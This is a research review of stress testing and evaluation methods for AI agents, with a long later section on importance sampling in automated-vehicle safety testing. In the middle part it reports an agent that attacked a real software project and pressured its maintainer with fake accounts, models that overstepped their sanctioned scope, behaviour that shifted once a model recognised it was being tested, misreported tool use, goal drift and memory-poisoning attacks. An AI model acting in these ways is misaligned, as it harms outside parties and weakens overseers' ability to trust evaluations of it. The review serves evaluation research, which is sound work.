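Li and colleagues argue that the accelerated-failure-time models describe the process better. The average squared error of these models' predicted survival probabilities was about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for proportional hazards. But the best overall fit used a Weibull curve, for which dividing every failure time by AF also multiplies the hazard by a constant, AF^k. Its success therefore can't show that stress acts on time rather than on the hazard. Another accelerated-failure-time model has a reported error of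 0.000 in round eight, although 52 of the 140 test conversations had not failed by then. No realistic model could predict so perfectly which ones would last, so the scoring may have mishandled the survivors.

Surprisingly, a larger total change in meaning over a conversation seemed to protect the models, lengthening survival by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. But the total can only grow as a conversation continues, so long survival may be producing the large totals. The study also reports that the quarter of conversations with the largest totals lasted a median of only 4.2 rounds, compared with about eight for the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

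The fitted model was more useful as a warning system. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two rounds ahead. It also raised false alerts in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. Ranking conversations by risk doesn't require converting the test results to normal-use conditions.

These factors may already be out of date. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models and found that most resisted the attacks significantly better than ordinary instruction-trained models, although misleading suggestions still worked on all nine.

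### Twenty chances to take the reward early

In the Stanford marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents the same choice at each of 20 steps, and eating the marshmallow ended the run. About 17% of the 84,540 runs ended early. The runs used eight models, many of them small or old.

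The main stressor was the character the agent played. Compared with an agent whose character had no stated preference, the odds of eating at any given step were about 4.2 times as high if the character craved marshmallows, 1.9 times as high if it merely liked them and 1.1 times as high if it was neutral. Few studies of agents have found such a graded response. Age had an even larger effect, with the odds 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult and 5.6 times for a senior. Seeing what other agents had chosen made no significant difference.

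These figures describe the risk at each step, so they aren't acceleration factors. When the risk per step is small, multiplying the odds by 4.2 also multiplies the hazard by about 4.2. How much sooner failures arrive depends on the Weibull shape parameter k.

| Shape of the hazard | Acceleration factor if stress multiplies the hazard by 4.2 |
|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (falling) | 18 |
| k = 1 (constant) | 4.2 |
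| k = 2 (rising) | 2.1 |

The shape of the hazard varied across the eight models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. A single multiplier for all eight therefore can't be converted into time the same way for each model, even within this game.

The character is also a poor analogue of heat, because it is in the instructions from the first step and doesn't build up. An agent that eats the marshmallow while playing a child who craves one may simply be playing the part well.

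The agents gave impulse or craving as the reason for 43% of failures in the first six steps but only 16% in the last six, when weighing costs and benefits (42%) and tiredness (20%) were more common. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models are most likely reproducing the way people write about waiting, and don't treat the stated reasons as evidence of what caused the choice. The reasons also varied with the character, so the stressor may have changed the kind of failure as well as its timing.

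### Tool faults

Real tools sometimes time out, reject requests or return incomplete data, and a tester can make these faults more frequent. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash this way in 1,280 runs of short tasks, such as booking a flight or processing a return. In the runs with added faults, about 17.5% of tool calls were made to go wrong.

The success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, and by 10 points for a more elaborate one that also reflected on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and the elaborate one from 35 of 52.

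Gupta also tested the types of fault separately, with 80 runs for each.

| Faults injected | Failed runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 1 |
| Partial replies only | 2 |
| A mixture | 3 |
| Refusals for too many requests only | 5 |

Gupta concludes that refusals do the most damage. This is plausible because some agents gave up after a refusal instead of trying again, but the differences are only a few runs in 80 and could easily be chance.

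The study reports how steeply success falls as faults become more frequent, but it tested only one fault level above zero, so the slope is based on two points. It used three levels for a different stressor, the wording of the task. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% when the instructions included paraphrases, distractions and corrections.

Faults have the advantage of being countable. Suppose a tool goes wrong once in 1,000 calls in ordinary use. One test call then exposes the agent to as many faults as 175 ordinary calls, and the simple agent would meet a fault it can't recover from about once in 5,200 ordinary calls. This assumes that the mix of faults is the same in the test as in ordinary use and that each fault does harm independently. The second assumption is doubtful for long runs, where failed calls and retries accumulate in the context. The tasks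 needed only about two to five tool calls on average, and as Khanal and colleagues point out, the study didn't vary their duration. It therefore can't show whether an agent copes as well with its hundredth fault as with its first.

### Corrupted memory

A tester can plant false or outdated entries in an agent's memory store instead of waiting for them to build up. Pan and colleagues cite attacks in which a planted entry steers the agent's later actions. The effect of a malicious entry is often closer to all-or-nothing than gradual, since the agent either retrieves the entry or doesn't.

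Outdated experience has a more graded effect. In the *Experience Rot* experiments, success fell as the amount of outdated experience rose across three levels. Such experience could also accumulate in real work, but it does harm only after a tool changes, so an acceleration factor would also depend on how often the tools in a particular job change.

### Conflicting goals

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) studied agents in a simulated trading job where making a profit conflicted with reducing emissions. In some runs, the agent first spent a phase pursuing the competing goal, and the experimenters then tested whether it would return to its assigned one. Longer phases produced stronger drift in all the agents, as did hostile pressure, though the amount varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

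This is a promising design for an accelerated test because the dose is exposure to the competing goal, which agents can also encounter in ordinary jobs. An evaluator could measure how long agents normally spend on a side goal, then test much longer phases. But the newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* mostly resisted direct pressure, and an evaluator can't estimate how quickly failures would arrive from a stressor that causes almost none. The evaluator would then have to raise the dose further or find a quantity that changes before the agent fails.

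### Evidence for each stressor

None of these experiments provides a tested factor for converting stressed running into ordinary running.

| Stressor | What it is meant to build up | Best measured response | Doses tried | Acceleration factor to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the context | Length or similar items | Little clear effect of length alone; about 21 points lost per doubling of similar items in one model | Several | None |
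| Errors in the history | Visible mistakes | Accuracy falls as the share of errors rises, except in some thinking models | Several | None |
| Frequent compaction | Number of compactions | Missing rules rise from 0.92 to 2.65 out of 3 between the first and thirtieth compaction | Several | None; nearly 6 if compactions alone set the pace |
| Hostile users | Objections to a correct answer | GPT-4o gives way nearly 7 times sooner when messages change abruptly in meaning | A continuous range | None; the factor compares hostile conversations only |
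| A tempting role | Nothing, since the role is fixed from the start | Odds of taking the reward early rise 4.2 times | Four levels of craving | None |
| Tool faults | Failed calls and retries | Success falls by 7.5 to 10 points | One above zero | None |
| Corrupted memory | Outdated or false entries | Success falls from 46% to 26% as outdated experience grows | Three | None |
| Conflicting goals | Time spent on a competing goal | Longer phases cause stronger drift | Several | None |

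## How to tell whether a stressed failure is the same failure

Before quoting an acceleration factor for an agent, an evaluator needs evidence that stress changes only the timing of failures. A guide from the standards body ASTM treats this as an assumption, though one crucial to the final estimate. With agents, the evaluator can check much of this assumption by reading, copying and editing the record of a run.

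### Comparing the survival curves

In an invented example, an agent does the same jobs with and without a stressor. Normal runs have a constant hazard and a median life of 40 hours, while stressed runs have a Weibull shape k of 3 and a median life of 2 hours. Failures arrive 20 times sooner under stress at the median, but the ratio differs at every other percentile.

| Share of runs that have failed | Time in normal runs | Time in stressed runs | Apparent acceleration factor |
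|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5 minutes | 14 minutes | 0.26 |
| 1% | 35 minutes | 29 minutes | 1.2 |
| 10% | 6.1 hours | 1.1 hours | 5.7 |
| 50% | 40 hours | 2 hours | 20 |
| 90% | 133 hours | 3 hours | 45 |

No single factor converts one column into the other, and the acceleration nearly vanishes at 1%, the level that matters to someone worried about rare failures. For about the first 27 minutes, stressed runs are less likely to have failed than normal ones. Escobar and Meeker allow for curves that cross in this way, when stress speeds up one part of a product's life and slows down another.

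The error can be large. Since 1% of stressed runs fail within 29 minutes, an evaluator who multiplies that time by 20 would expect 1% of normal runs to fail within about 10 hours, but about 16% actually do.

Fitting k separately to each group would reveal the problem. If every run continues until it fails, eight or ten failures in each group are usually enough to tell k = 1 from k = 3. Telling 1 from 1.5 takes about 60 failures in each group. Even this smaller difference would reduce a factor of 20 at the median to about 5 at the point where 1% of runs have failed.

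A prediction is sometimes still possible when the shape changes. *Optimal Accelerated Life Testing Sampling Plan Design* (2026) plans tests with a model in which the shape and scale of the Weibull curve both vary with stress. An evaluator with results at several doses could estimate how k changes and extrapolate it along with the scale. This would give a predicted curve for normal runs instead of a single factor, but the curve would depend on two extrapolations.

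### Sorting and repairing the failures

Curves with the same shape can still come from different mechanisms, as in the earlier example of a chip with a masked failure mode. The evaluator should therefore sort both the normal and the stressed failures by type. Suppose 18 of 30 normal failures come from a forgotten rule, 9 from editing the wrong file and 3 from giving up early, while under frequent compaction the numbers are 27, 2 and 1. The mix has changed, but each type might still have its own acceleration factor. If so, and if the types are independent, the evaluator can analyse them separately, as engineers do with electronic components.

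A failure type that never occurs in normal runs should stay out of the estimate. But it is hard to be sure from a small sample that a type never occurs, because one that causes 5% of normal failures has about a one in five chance of being absent from a sample of 30.

Two failures of the same type can also have different causes. An agent might pay the wrong supplier because two names are similar, or because a summary left out the instruction for telling them apart. To check whether a stressed run and a normal run failed for the same reason, the evaluator can copy both just before each mistake, restore the missing instruction, and let them continue. The mistakes probably share a cause if this prevents both, and probably don't if it prevents only the one in the stressed run.

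Removing the stressor is a weaker test. If an agent recovers once the hostile messages stop, the messages caused that failure, but this doesn't explain failures in runs without them. The test does show whether the damage lasts. A corroded chip stays corroded after it cools, so an agent that recovers immediately hasn't aged the way the chip has.

The evaluator also needs several doses, with the lowest close to normal. Suppose tool faults at 4, 8 and 16 times the normal rate give median lives of 20, 10 and 5 tasks. These points lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales, which predicts a median of 80 tasks at the normal rate. If 32 times the normal rate gives a median of one task instead of the predicted 2.5, that dose has probably introduced a new kind of failure. With an agent, it might also have made the situation so implausible that the agent began to treat it as a test.

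### Predicting results that nobody used in the fit

The most convincing check is to predict the outcomes of normal runs that were not used in the fit. In the invented example, only twenty normal runs of ten hours each would be needed. With a factor of 20, each run would be predicted to have about a 1% chance of failing, or 0.2 failures on average across all twenty, but about three would fail.

OpenAI has done a check of this kind, though on chat replies instead of long runs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They took the openings of real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They compared this replay method with "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led models to misbehave.

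The challenging prompts are a kind of stress test, and they were a poor guide to ordinary use. In 13 cases where the real rate had changed by at least half, results from these prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 7 times, about what chance would give, while results from replay did so 12 times.

Williams and colleagues used earlier GPT-5 models to fit a straight line between the logarithm of the score on the challenging prompts and the logarithm of the real rate, then used that line to convert scores into real rates. This relationship has the same form as the inverse power law for voltage. Replay still gave the better estimate in 6 of 9 categories.

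Overall, replay did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

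### Artificial and natural history

Filler text can cause failures that an agent's ordinary history doesn't. In Serval's bookkeeping task, added irrelevant text broke the numbering, which had been perfect in ordinary runs. An evaluator who treated the filler as a faster version of a long run would have wrongly predicted the same failure in ordinary runs of that length.

Real history borrowed from another model may be a better substitute. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, which let them separate the forecast error caused by using an older model's conversations from the error caused by differences between the replay system and the real one. The differences between the systems caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but each replay covered a single reply, so small differences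 had no time to build up.

Evaluators could test the realism of stressed histories with a method from the same work. A model saw two continuations of the same coding session, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when the simulator could use the original session, the matching version of the code, past tool replies and read-only network access. If a model can easily tell a stressed history from a natural one, the agent under test may be able to as well.

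A direct comparison would run one copy of an agent on real long histories and a second copy on filler of the same length, then sort each copy's failures by type. If the two copies fail in different ways, length alone doesn't explain the failures.

### When the agent notices the test

Unlike a chip in an oven, a language model may behave better because it suspects a test. Evaluation awareness means a model recognises a test, or acts as if it does. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 as part of a study of ChatGPT traffic from August 2025 to March 2026. Separate copies of the model read complete records and classified each as real use or a test. Another program searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

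| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

The classifications seem to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it while working, so neither column shows how much awareness affected the results.

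More realistic tests are possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The models could not reliably tell the test records from real ones, and the study found no confirmed sabotage.

Measuring how much awareness of a test changes behaviour is harder. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% when it didn't. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. This is only a correlation, and an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution. Awareness also didn't always make models safer. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the right answer in a test, but guessed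 that it was supposed to pour the liquid, and poured it.

Even a moderate effect of test awareness could distort a stress test. Suppose an agent acts unsafely 24% of the time when it suspects a test and 39% of the time otherwise, and that a stressor affects it only by making it suspect a test. If a low dose makes it suspicious in 10% of runs and a high dose in 60%, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour will fall from 37.5% to 30%, and the stressor will appear to make the agent safer. An evaluator should therefore measure awareness at every dose and in normal runs, and be wary of a dose-response curve if awareness changes with dose.

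Researchers can also directly change a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for doing this in six open-weight models. The method compares a model's internal activity during ordinary conversations and during tests, finds a direction that separates the two, and adds a multiple of that direction while the model works.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shifting the model's internal activity along the direction that distinguishes tests from real use changed its behaviour on three tasks, and matched random shifts reproduced none of the effects. This experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. But the shift also made the model slightly less accurate in general, and a large agent halfway through a long job may respond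 differently.

### Telling a model that its target is real

An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may decide that its actions can't hurt anyone and behave worse, so a test would overestimate its misbehaviour in real use. If it thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better, and the test would underestimate that misbehaviour.

An accident in July 2026 let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, study the first possibility. The institute had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting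 it. The model referred to its targets as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by restarting the original run from a late point, just before the model submitted its code. They compacted the record up to then into a summary and added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the attack would affect real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated its tools' replies. They did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

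Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But about four clarifications were usually enough for it to say, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

A mistaken belief that a sentence or two could correct therefore doesn't explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, although the model may not have believed the clarifications while it was working. The edited summary also kept a ranked list of next steps that included the attack, so the model may have been following a plan already under way. Ordinary summaries contain plans too, so this feature of the replay is realistic.

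As the attack went on, the model also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid reasons for that answer. Yet in 18 of the 25 runs examined, another model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. Measuring awareness only at the start of a long run would miss this change.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were.

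| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
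| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 might well have a higher rate in an easier exercise. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it filled its context before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs. Those runs ended early and would count as incomplete in a survival analysis.

Models' suspicion that they were being tested may have raised or lowered the other figures. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and this belief may have made it more willing to attack. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that it sometimes pointed to flaws in the simulation that did not exist. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Their lower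 attack rate could therefore come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both.

### Using stress to find weak points

Despite these doubts, evaluators can use stress tests as engineers use HALT, to find weaknesses to fix. This use doesn't require an acceleration factor.

Stress testing helps find weaknesses because it produces failures to study. NIST notes that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. Stress may be the only practical way to see rare failures in language models. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests to look for rarer problems. An agent that attacks a stranger's software project in a simulation has a serious fault, no matter how often it would do so in ordinary use.

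The harder objection is that fixing such faults may do little for ordinary long runs. In the invented example from the start of this section, suppose one failure type accounts for 90% of the hazard under stress but only 10% in normal runs. Removing it would more than double the median life under stress, from 2 hours to 4.3, but would raise the median for normal runs only from 40 hours to about 44.

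Training against a stress test could also teach a model to recognise the test. A developer can check for both problems by taking copies of ordinary long runs, saved from shortly before they failed, and letting the repaired agent continue from there. If it still fails about as often as the old agent, the repair has probably fixed only the failures that occur under stress.

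## Oversampling dangerous moments: the automated-vehicle method

A stress test makes a system fail sooner, and the tester then has to work out how much sooner. Researchers who test automated vehicles have a method that avoids this step. They leave the car unchanged, put it in dangerous traffic far more often than ordinary driving would, and weight each result by how common that situation is on real roads. Each situation could happen on an ordinary drive, so the tester doesn't need to know how stress affects the car.

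The method exists because serious crashes are rare per mile. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) gives the US rates for 2013 as about one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 99 million miles. At that rate, someone driving 14,000 miles a year would be in a fatal crash about once every 7,000 years on average. If the crash rate is constant, an automated car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. The test might have to be repeated in full for each new version of the car's software.

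Simulation is cheaper than driving, but nearly all the traffic in a realistic simulator is uneventful. Some safety programmes instead test cars on a fixed list of difficult situations. Zhao and colleagues object that manufacturers can tune a car to pass a known list, and that nobody knows how the results relate to real roads. Searching for the worst possible situation has a similar problem, because it doesn't show how often drivers would encounter the weaknesses it finds.

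### Weighting each crash

Let x describe one test case, such as how close another car cuts in and how fast it is going. Let f(x) be the probability of that case in ordinary driving, and let I(x) be 1 if the automated car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate per case is the average of I over ordinary driving:

p = Σ I(x) f(x).

A tester can estimate p directly by drawing n cases from f and counting the crashes. To get within 20% of the true rate with 80% confidence, the tester needs about 41/p cases, enough to see about 41 crashes. If one case in 200,000 ends in a crash, the tester needs about 8.2 million cases.

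Importance sampling draws the cases from a different distribution q, the proposal, in which dangerous cases are common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x).

This is an average over cases drawn from q, in which a crash counts as f(x)/q(x) instead of 1. That weight is the likelihood ratio, L(x). The estimate from n tests is therefore

(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) L(xᵢ).

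Suppose one lane change in 10,000 is a hard cut-in, and the automated car crashes in 5% of hard cut-ins and never otherwise. The true rate is five crashes per million lane changes. The tester chooses a proposal in which half the cases are hard cut-ins, so each hard cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests, about 500 are hard cut-ins and about 25 end in a crash. The weighted total is 25 × 0.0002 = 0.005, and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives five crashes per million. About 1,600 such tests give the same precision as 8.2 million ordinary ones.

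The estimate is unbiased, which means that if the tester repeated the exercise many times, the results would average p. This holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every case that can occur in ordinary driving and end in a crash. If the proposal leaves out motorcycles, the tests will contain no motorcycle crashes, and weighting the results cannot correct for that.

Even when this condition is met, a single estimate can be unreliable. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in one ordinary lane change in 100,000, because low sun blinds its camera. The true rate is then 15 per million. The proposal includes only 500 ordinary lane changes in 1,000 tests, so there is a 99.5% chance that the tester sees no such crash and reports about five per million, with a 95% interval of roughly three to seven. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single sun-related crash has a weight of 2 and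 pushes the estimate to about 2,000 per million. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who runs the exercise once will probably report about a third of the true rate.

### Finding a good proposal

The ideal proposal contains only cases that end in a crash, in the same proportions as in ordinary driving:

q*(x) = I(x) f(x) / p.

Every test would then end in a crash with a weight of exactly p, so one test would give the right answer. This proposal is useful as a target, but nobody can use it directly because its formula contains p, the number the tester is trying to find.

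The cross-entropy method searches for a practical proposal that is close to the ideal one. The tester chooses a family of distributions q_θ with an adjustable parameter θ, then looks for the θ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

Σ q*(x) log [q*(x) / q_θ(x)].

Only the log q_θ(x) part depends on θ, so minimising the divergence means maximising Σ I(x) f(x) log q_θ(x). The unknown p has dropped out, since it only multiplied the whole expression. The tester can estimate this sum from cases already simulated, using the same weights as before. In practice, each round has three steps:

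1. Simulate a batch of cases from the current proposal.
2. Keep the crashes and give each its likelihood ratio L.
3. Fit the family to those weighted crashes, and use the result as the next proposal.

If the family is the exponential distribution, the new mean is the weighted average of x among the crashes, Σ L(xᵢ)xᵢ / Σ L(xᵢ).

The first batch may contain no crashes, which leaves no crash data to fit. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) start with a more common event, such as coming within a certain distance of the other car, and tighten the definition each round until only crashes count. They also prevent the search from assigning zero probability to any part of the distribution just because one batch had no crashes there.

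### A car that cuts in

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to one dangerous situation, in which a human driver changes lanes in front of an automated car. Their data came from a large study of ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 98 cars had equipment to measure the distance to other vehicles. The recordings contained 403,581 lane changes. The researchers built their model from the about 174,000 in which the gap between the two cars was shrinking.

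The model describes each lane change with three variables: the speed of the car cutting in, its distance from the car behind, and the time until they would collide if neither changed speed. The speeds came directly from the recordings. For the other two variables, the researchers fitted standard curves to the data, then altered those curves using the cross-entropy search.

The automated car was also simulated. It had cruise control that kept its distance from the car in front, and emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo. Zhao and colleagues warn that this model may not represent the real braking system well. They estimated the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries. A conflict occurred when the automated car entered a zone around the other car that extended 30 feet behind its rear bumper, and a crash occurred when the gap between the cars reached zero. For injuries, they used a formula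 that gives the chance of at least a moderate injury from the difference in the cars' speeds at impact.

The proposal the search found for conflicts mainly shortened the distance between the cars, while the one for crashes mainly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brake. The table compares the driving needed to reach the same precision, within 20% at 80% confidence.

| Event | Ordinary driving | Simulated driving with oversampling | Ratio |
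|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,800 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

These ratios compare how much testing two methods need. They are not acceleration factors like those used for lamps and chips, because a mile in the simulation doesn't age the car by 2,800 miles.

Most of the saving for conflicts came from skipping the road between lane changes. The recorded cars met a closing cut-in once every 7.64 miles, but the simulation covered only the cut-in itself, an average of about 70 metres. This reduced the distance by a factor of about 170, and would have done so without any oversampling. Importance sampling contributed a further factor of 16 by reducing the number of simulated lane changes needed for the estimate from about 5,900 to 364.

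The factor of 16 also leaves out the simulations used to find the proposal. The search simulated 100 lane changes per round, and the researchers used the settings from the tenth round, so the search took more simulations than the final estimate. A tester could offset these extra simulations by reusing the proposal for several similar cars.

Importance sampling helps much more with crashes, which are rarer. Huang and colleagues used the same recorded lane changes and estimated that ordinary sampling would take 55 million simulations. Their best proposal distribution took 7,840, about 7,000 times fewer. Finding that distribution took another 24,000 simulations, so the overall reduction was about 1,700-fold.

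### From one lane change to a whole road

Three variables can describe a cut-in, but a drive along a busy motorway involves many cars, each making a new decision every second. If the tester changes the probabilities of all those decisions, the weight of a test is the product of all their likelihood ratios. The product of many varying ratios is usually tiny and occasionally enormous, so a few tests dominate the estimate.

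Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) give a lower limit for this effect in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. The variance of a single weighted result is at least p²(e^D − 1), where D is the divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. D grows in proportion to the number of altered decisions. If each altered decision adds 0.1 to D, the multiplier e^D − 1 is 1.7 for ten decisions and about 22,000 for a hundred.

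The solution is to alter very few decisions. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so the other traffic can behave normally. Once a second, a program scores each manoeuvre that each nearby car could make, multiplying how often human drivers make it by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the automated car. The program then adds up the scores for each nearby car. The car with the highest total becomes the adversary for that moment, and the program makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for that car alone.

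The program can't predict exactly how the automated car will react, so it uses a simpler stand-in model to estimate the chance of a crash. To limit the error from a poor stand-in, the adversary still draws its manoeuvre from the ordinary distribution some of the time. Feng and colleagues recommend doing this half the time, so that every ordinary manoeuvre is at least half as likely as on a real road. The weight from one altered decision therefore can't exceed 2.

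The researchers tested two simulated cars on 400-metre stretches of motorway, altering fewer than 2% of the surrounding vehicles' manoeuvres. The estimate for the first car took 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. The estimate for the second took 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. The traffic and the method were the same for both, so a reduction measured on one car can't be assumed for another.

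*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-designed rule with a neural network that learns how likely the adversary should be to make a dangerous move. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it receives, failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost all the training data came from moments when no crash was near. The researchers removed those moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, and joined the critical ones together. The network then learned the task from the remaining data.

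Mcity, the University of Michigan centre where some of the tests took place, describes this as removing the long spans when other road users behave as expected. These spans are removed only from the data used to train the traffic. During a test, the automated car still drives the whole distance, including the quiet stretches.

On the same kind of 400-metre motorway stretch, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 300, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the weights were uneven. Reaching the chosen precision took about 290 crashes in the trained traffic, whereas about 30 would have been enough in ordinary traffic.

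| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 400 metres | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times |
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

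The last two rows come from a real Lincoln car with open-source driving software. It drove on empty test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what it sensed, so the crashes hurt nobody. These are the most impressive reductions in testing, but nobody drove 25 million ordinary tests on a track to confirm the crash rate. The evidence that the weighting works comes from simulation, where the researchers ran 234 million ordinary tests and got matching rates for each type of crash.

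When the network trained on traffic that it controlled, it produced more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. A tester who judged the method by how many crashes it found would have preferred the version that underestimated the crash rate. The researchers corrected the underestimate by training the network on traffic that followed a separate, unchanging rule.

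Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dropping the quiet moments from training is harmless if those moments contribute nothing, on average, to the direction in which training should adjust the network. The reduced data then give the same average direction as the full data, with much less noise. They add that learning gets harder as cars improve, because a safer car provides fewer failures to learn from, and that many existing methods can still handle only short scenes with a few moving objects.

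### Checks against real crashes

Agreement between two simulations shows that the weights are right, but both simulations could rely on the same inaccurate model of traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated traffic with police crash reports from a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. In about 15,000 simulated hours, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with a real rate of 1.21.

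The simulator's match with real crash statistics is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the researchers adjusted how often a dangerous manoeuvre goes ahead in the simulator to produce that match. The real crashes also involved human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car. A stronger test would be to calibrate the simulator at one roundabout and use it to predict the crashes at another.

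In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected test cases from recordings instead of using simulated drivers. They started with about 56,000 fifteen-second stretches of ordinary American driving and 90 crashes, and chose 118 cases that include both common and extreme situations. They weighted the cases so that together they resemble the whole collection. A car's weighted failures then give an estimate of its crash rate relative to human drivers.

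As a check, they scored the human drivers in the recordings as if they were the system under test. The result should be 1, and the method gave 1.18, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 3.14. The interval includes 1, but it is too wide to distinguish a car that is twice as safe as a human driver from one that is twice as dangerous. The check also uses the same recordings that supplied the cases, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict an automated car's crashes.

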